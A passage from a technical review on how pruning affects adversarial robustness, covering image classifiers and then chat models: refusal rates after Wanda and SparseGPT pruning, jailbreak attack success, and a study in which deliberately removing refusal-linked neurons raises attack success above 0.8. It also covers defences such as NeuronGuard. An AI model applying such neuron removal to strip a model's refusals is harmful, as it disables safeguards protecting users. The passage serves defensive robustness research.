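One can therefore predict fairly well, before pruning, which images are at risk. Piras and colleagues suggest weighting training images according to their distance from the boundary, but they did not test this. They also did not compare against a second dense network trained from another random seed. Such a network would probably also disagree with the first mostly on images near the boundary, so the pattern may not be specific to pruning.

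The result concerns mistakes on clean images, but the images that matter for robust accuracy are those just over 8/255 from the decision boundary. An attacker can already push any closer image across the boundary, so if pruning makes the network misclassify one, this lowers clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. If pruning moves the boundary 2/255 closer to an image that was 9/255 away, the network still classifies the clean image correctly, but the attack can now succeed. The paper does not count these images.

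### Failed reproductions and narrow coverage

Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of two of the methods on CIFAR-10. Their results were about 5 points lower for MAD and about 15 points lower for Robust Scratch Tickets, which searches for a robust subnetwork inside a randomly initialised network and never trains its weights. For two other methods, Bayesian Connectivity Sampling and the smooth-kernel method of Zhong and colleagues, they could not fix the public code or adapt it to the chosen networks.

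Much of MAD's shortfall on VGG16 existed before pruning. The benchmark's dense network scored 40.3% and its pruned version 39.8% at 90% sparsity, while Lee and colleagues reported 45.9% and 45.1%. The benchmark's scores are more than five points lower, but pruning lowered the score by less than a point in both cases. Zhao and Wressnegger could not fully reproduce MAD either, so they compared HARP with MAD's published figures, starting from the dense networks that Lee and colleagues had released. The two methods were about equally robust under PGD at 90% sparsity. HARP was more robust at higher sparsity, and at 99.9% it was about as robust as MAD at 99%.

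In the benchmark, Robust Scratch Tickets at 90% sparsity reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet18 and 27.0% on VGG16. In the later S2AP experiments, Piras, Zhao and colleagues measured 34.4% on ResNet18 and 13.2% on VGG16. Because the two studies disagree even on which network does better, neither pair of scores is strong evidence about the method itself.

The benchmark's tables also give one score per network, with no spread across repeated runs. In the S2AP experiments, HYDRA's robust accuracy on ResNet18 had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.4 points, so gaps of a point or two between methods in the benchmark could be chance. The benchmark has no dense baseline for methods that prune before or during training, so Flying Bird's high scores cannot show how much robustness it preserved.

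Coverage is also narrow, since only four methods prune filters and nearly all the images are 32 by 32 pixels. Piras and colleagues tested only HARP and HYDRA on ImageNet, using each to remove individual weights from a ResNet50. HARP scored 23.35% at 90% sparsity and 12.56% at 99%, about two percentage points above HYDRA at both sparsities.

The re-evaluation includes no score for the dense ResNet50, and the scores in other sources differ. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 28.8% under AutoAttack. The S2AP paper lists 36.8% for what it describes as their network, with the same clean accuracy. HARP's loss at 90% sparsity is about 5 points measured against the first figure and about 13 against the second.

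## Pruning and attacks on language models

Researchers can compare attacks on image classifiers because most studies use the same perturbation budget, 8/255. Language models have no such standard. They read text as discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel. Instead, the attacker looks for a prompt that gets around the model's training, known as a jailbreak when the target is a chat model. An attacker who has the weights can also change the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

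Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so lower is better. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe response, as judged by another language model. For text classifiers, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts the examples that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

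Studies of pruned chat models often measure the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, a simpler test that involves no attack. A drop in this rate is a serious fault, but it is closer to a loss of clean accuracy than of robust accuracy.

### A pruned copy for generating training attacks

He and colleagues prune a model to make adversarial training cheaper, and they never deploy the pruned copy. They start from latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes a model's activations at one layer instead of its text. Eight steps of PGD take about two thirds of the computation, so they run the attack on a smaller model:

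1. Run PGD on the pruned copy to find a harmful change to the activations.
2. Apply the same change to the full model and measure the adversarial loss there.
3. Update a small add-on that corrects the full model's activations, and leave the original weights frozen.

The pruning is structured. It removes whole neurons from the MLP blocks, the fully connected parts of a transformer, which hold about two thirds of its parameters. Neuron j in layer l gets the score

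$$s_{l,j} = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \left| a_{t,j}^{(l)} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}} \right|$$

where a is the neuron's activation at token t. This is the first-order score that Molchanov and colleagues used for image channels, except that the absolute value comes before the sum over positions, so contributions from different tokens cannot cancel. He and colleagues compute it on clean training text, rank the neurons of all layers together and remove the lowest. It is therefore a clean score, even though its purpose is to preserve attacks.

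They compared it with random selection and with activation-difference scoring, which is based on the common method of finding important components by comparing their average activations on different kinds of input. A neuron can be much more active on one kind of text and still have little effect on the loss. Activation times gradient would give such a neuron a low score, while activation difference could give it a high one.

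The table shows attack success rates for Pythia-1.4B, a language model fine-tuned either to classify film reviews as positive or negative or to detect spam. The attack uses gradients to choose a short string of text to append to the input.

| Neurons pruned from the copy | Selection rule | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 25% | Activation times gradient | 0.33 | 0.08 |
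| 25% | Random | 0.95 | – |
| 25% | Activation difference | 0.97 | – |
| 50% | Activation times gradient | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75% | Activation times gradient | 0.95 | – |
| No adversarial training | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These success rates are for attacks on the full, unpruned classifier with its trained add-on, so neither the 0.89 at 50% pruning nor the 0.33 at 25% shows how easily a pruned classifier can be fooled. The 0.89 means that attacks generated on the pruned copy were too different from attacks on the full model to be useful for training.

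Results differed greatly between selection rules. Adversarial training barely helped with random or activation-difference selection. The difference between 0.26 and 0.33 is seven of the 100 test examples, so it could be chance. On spam, the pruned copy gave better training than the full model.

A theorem in the same paper may explain this. It bounds how much progress PGD loses by working on the pruned copy, using the square root of the sum of (activation × gradient)² over the removed neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are removed at random, this sum is on average a quarter of the sum over all neurons, so its square root is about half as large. Removing the neurons with the smallest products keeps the bound as low as possible. However, the theorem uses products measured during the attack, while the paper ranks neurons using clean text.

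How much each method prunes from each layer could also explain part of the gap, as it could for the saliency scores on images. Pruning by the activation-times-gradient score removed neurons mainly from the late layers and kept most of those in the early and middle layers, whereas random selection removes about the same share from every layer.

Pruning 25% of the neurons reduced the computation per training step by about 20%. Together with the small add-on, the method used 29.6% less computation on average than latent adversarial training of all the weights, but it gave weaker protection. For film reviews on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 0.15, compared with 0.02 when all the weights were trained.

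### Refusal after removing single weights

In *UniComp*, a comparison of compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested the pruned models themselves. They removed half the weights of two chat models, without retraining, using two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda scores each weight by its magnitude and the size of the activations it multiplies. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the damage. They ran each method in an unstructured version and in a semi-structured "2:4" version, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Some graphics cards can skip zeros in that pattern. The 2:4 Llama model produced text about 70% faster than the dense one, but the unstructured version was hardly faster.

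The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Dense | Wanda, unstructured | SparseGPT, unstructured | Wanda, 2:4 | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 77.9% | 80.1% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0% | 85.9% | 81.9% | 83.8% | 79.4% |

Unstructured pruning reduced refusal by 5 to 9 points, and the 2:4 pattern reduced it by 7 to 27. Refusal declined less than some other abilities. For example, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5% after unstructured pruning with Wanda.

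The overall safety score in the same study does not reflect this loss clearly, because it averages refusal of harmful requests with resistance to jailbreaks and the ability to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Pruning Llama with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from 87% to 60%, but the model kept 95.7% of its original safety score because the other two parts of the score rose.

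The jailbreak results are unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak responses, compared with all 13 for plain harmful requests. Several jailbreak scores also match scores in the plain-request column to two decimal places, often for a different model or method, which suggests a copying error. Von Rad and colleagues found no correlation between a compressed model's safety and its general performance, but that finding uses the combined score, so it has the same weakness.

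Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, measured something nearer to robust accuracy with the same two pruning methods. Their robustness score covers deliberately altered text, noisy instructions and unfamiliar kinds of input, but not refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 71.6% to about 61% with unstructured pruning, and to 56.8% or 47.3% with the 2:4 pattern, depending on the method. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 80% of its original score when pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, while von Rad and colleagues report 97% for the same model and method. The two groups used different sample texts to choose which weights to remove and may have combined the tests differently, so neither figure is a firm estimate.

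### Refusal after removing larger parts

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the transformer blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. The pruned models also lost almost all their ability to use tools and do mathematics, so the loss of refusal was part of a general breakdown. The test counts a response as a refusal only if it contains one of 27 stock phrases, so a garbled answer counts as a failure to refuse even if it is useless.

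Brief fine-tuning then shifted refusal rates in different directions, depending on the data. The dense Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included refusals written by the dense model restored both the refusal of unsafe prompts and the excessive caution. After fine-tuning on a mixture without safety examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Averaging the rates of refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones gives 0.73 for the dense model and 0.72 for this one, although this one refused about half as many unsafe prompts. Natural fine-tuning had a similar effect on pruned image classifiers.

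Much longer retraining does not guarantee refusal either. Von Rad and colleagues tested two public models made by halving Llama-3.1-8B, one by depth and the other by width, and then training the result to imitate the original. Both refused 36% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the unpruned model. If the retraining data contained few refusals, the retraining may have caused as much of the drop as the pruning did. A Qwen model compressed by 43% with a gentler combination of pruning and distillation refused 81%, ten percentage points less than the original.

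Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested structured pruning on adversarial prompts. Their method chooses which channels to skip while the model is running. If a prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts, it keeps the channels most active on such prompts. At 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of the time with this rule, 38% with a standard rule and 32% with random selection. The choice of channels therefore affects refusal too, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent figures. With the dense model's decisions taken as correct, the rate of wrongly accepted prompts is 31% for the standard rule and 25% for the new one in the paper's table, but 35% and 22% in its text.

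### Where the evidence is thinner than for images

In the better image studies, researchers attack the pruned network itself and compare it with an adversarially trained parent under the same attack. These measurements of chat models after ordinary pruning all use plain requests or fixed sets of prompts instead, and an attacker who adapted the prompts to the pruned model might succeed more often. Chat models also have no widely used equivalent of AutoAttack, and the judge that decides whether a response is harmful can be wrong.

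The sparsity levels that image classifiers tolerate can't be assumed to hold for chat models. A ResNet18 can keep most of its robustness on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of its weights, but the chat models lost refusals at 50% sparsity or after losing an eighth of their blocks. Most of the chat models had not been retrained at that point, so the comparison is unfair. None of these studies ran HYDRA, HARP or other image methods on chat models, so the rankings of those methods can't be assumed to hold either. The studies also didn't test how much jailbreak resistance adversarial fine-tuning restores to a pruned chat model. He and colleagues worked only with classifiers and left jailbreaks of models that write free text to future work.

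Earlier research does not settle the question. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) presented pruning as a defence against jailbreaks. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that compression affected fairness, toxicity and robustness differently.

### Does refusal depend on a few neurons?

Ordinary pruning removes weights without considering their role in safety. If refusal depended on a small group of neurons, a model could suddenly lose the ability to refuse when pruning happened to remove them, and an attacker could remove them on purpose. Gao and colleagues tested deliberate removal on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning the models to classify film reviews.

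| Model | Jailbreak prompts, no defence | Targeted neuron removal, no defence | Targeted neuron removal, NeuronGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15–0.35 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23–0.41 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.15–0.30 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Removing neurons chosen for their role in refusal lowered refusal far more than any of the five kinds of jailbreak prompt did. This supports the idea that refusal in these models is concentrated. But it is weak evidence about the effect of Wanda or SparseGPT, which don't target those neurons. Unstructured pruning with Wanda removed half the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and lowered refusal by only nine points.

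NeuronGuard fine-tunes a model so that refusal depends on more neurons. It identifies the 5% of neurons in each layer most closely tied to recognising harmful requests, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them. It also penalises differences between the model's outputs with and without those neurons. Every 200 steps it identifies the neurons again, since other neurons will have taken over part of their function. When Gao and colleagues chose the neurons only once, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 0.04 to 0.29.

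The defence reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, though Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The paper's proof is weaker than its experiments because it compares upper limits on attack success rather than the rates themselves, and assumes that an attacker can exploit each safety neuron independently. It also assumes that neurons switched off in training can no longer be attacked, and leaves out the new neurons that take over refusal, which an attacker could target next. Gao and colleagues did test attackers who knew how the defence worked, and report that it remained effective.

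Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, reached a similar result by gradually removing safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning and training the rest of the model to refuse. They report that this cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%, across four models. A model can therefore refuse without the neurons it originally relied on to do so, and refusal seems to be concentrated in those neurons because of the usual training rather than because the rest of the model lacks the capacity for it.

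Pruning can also increase refusal if it targets the weights that contribute to harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that refusals rose from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of test prompts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing weights linked to harmful output raised refusal in models with safety training but lowered it in models without any. These methods search for particular weights, so their results don't suggest that ordinary pruning would make a chat model safer. A more useful test for someone who needs a small model would be to train a chat model with NeuronGuard, compress it with Wanda or by removing blocks, and measure whether it keeps more of its refusals than an ordinary model.
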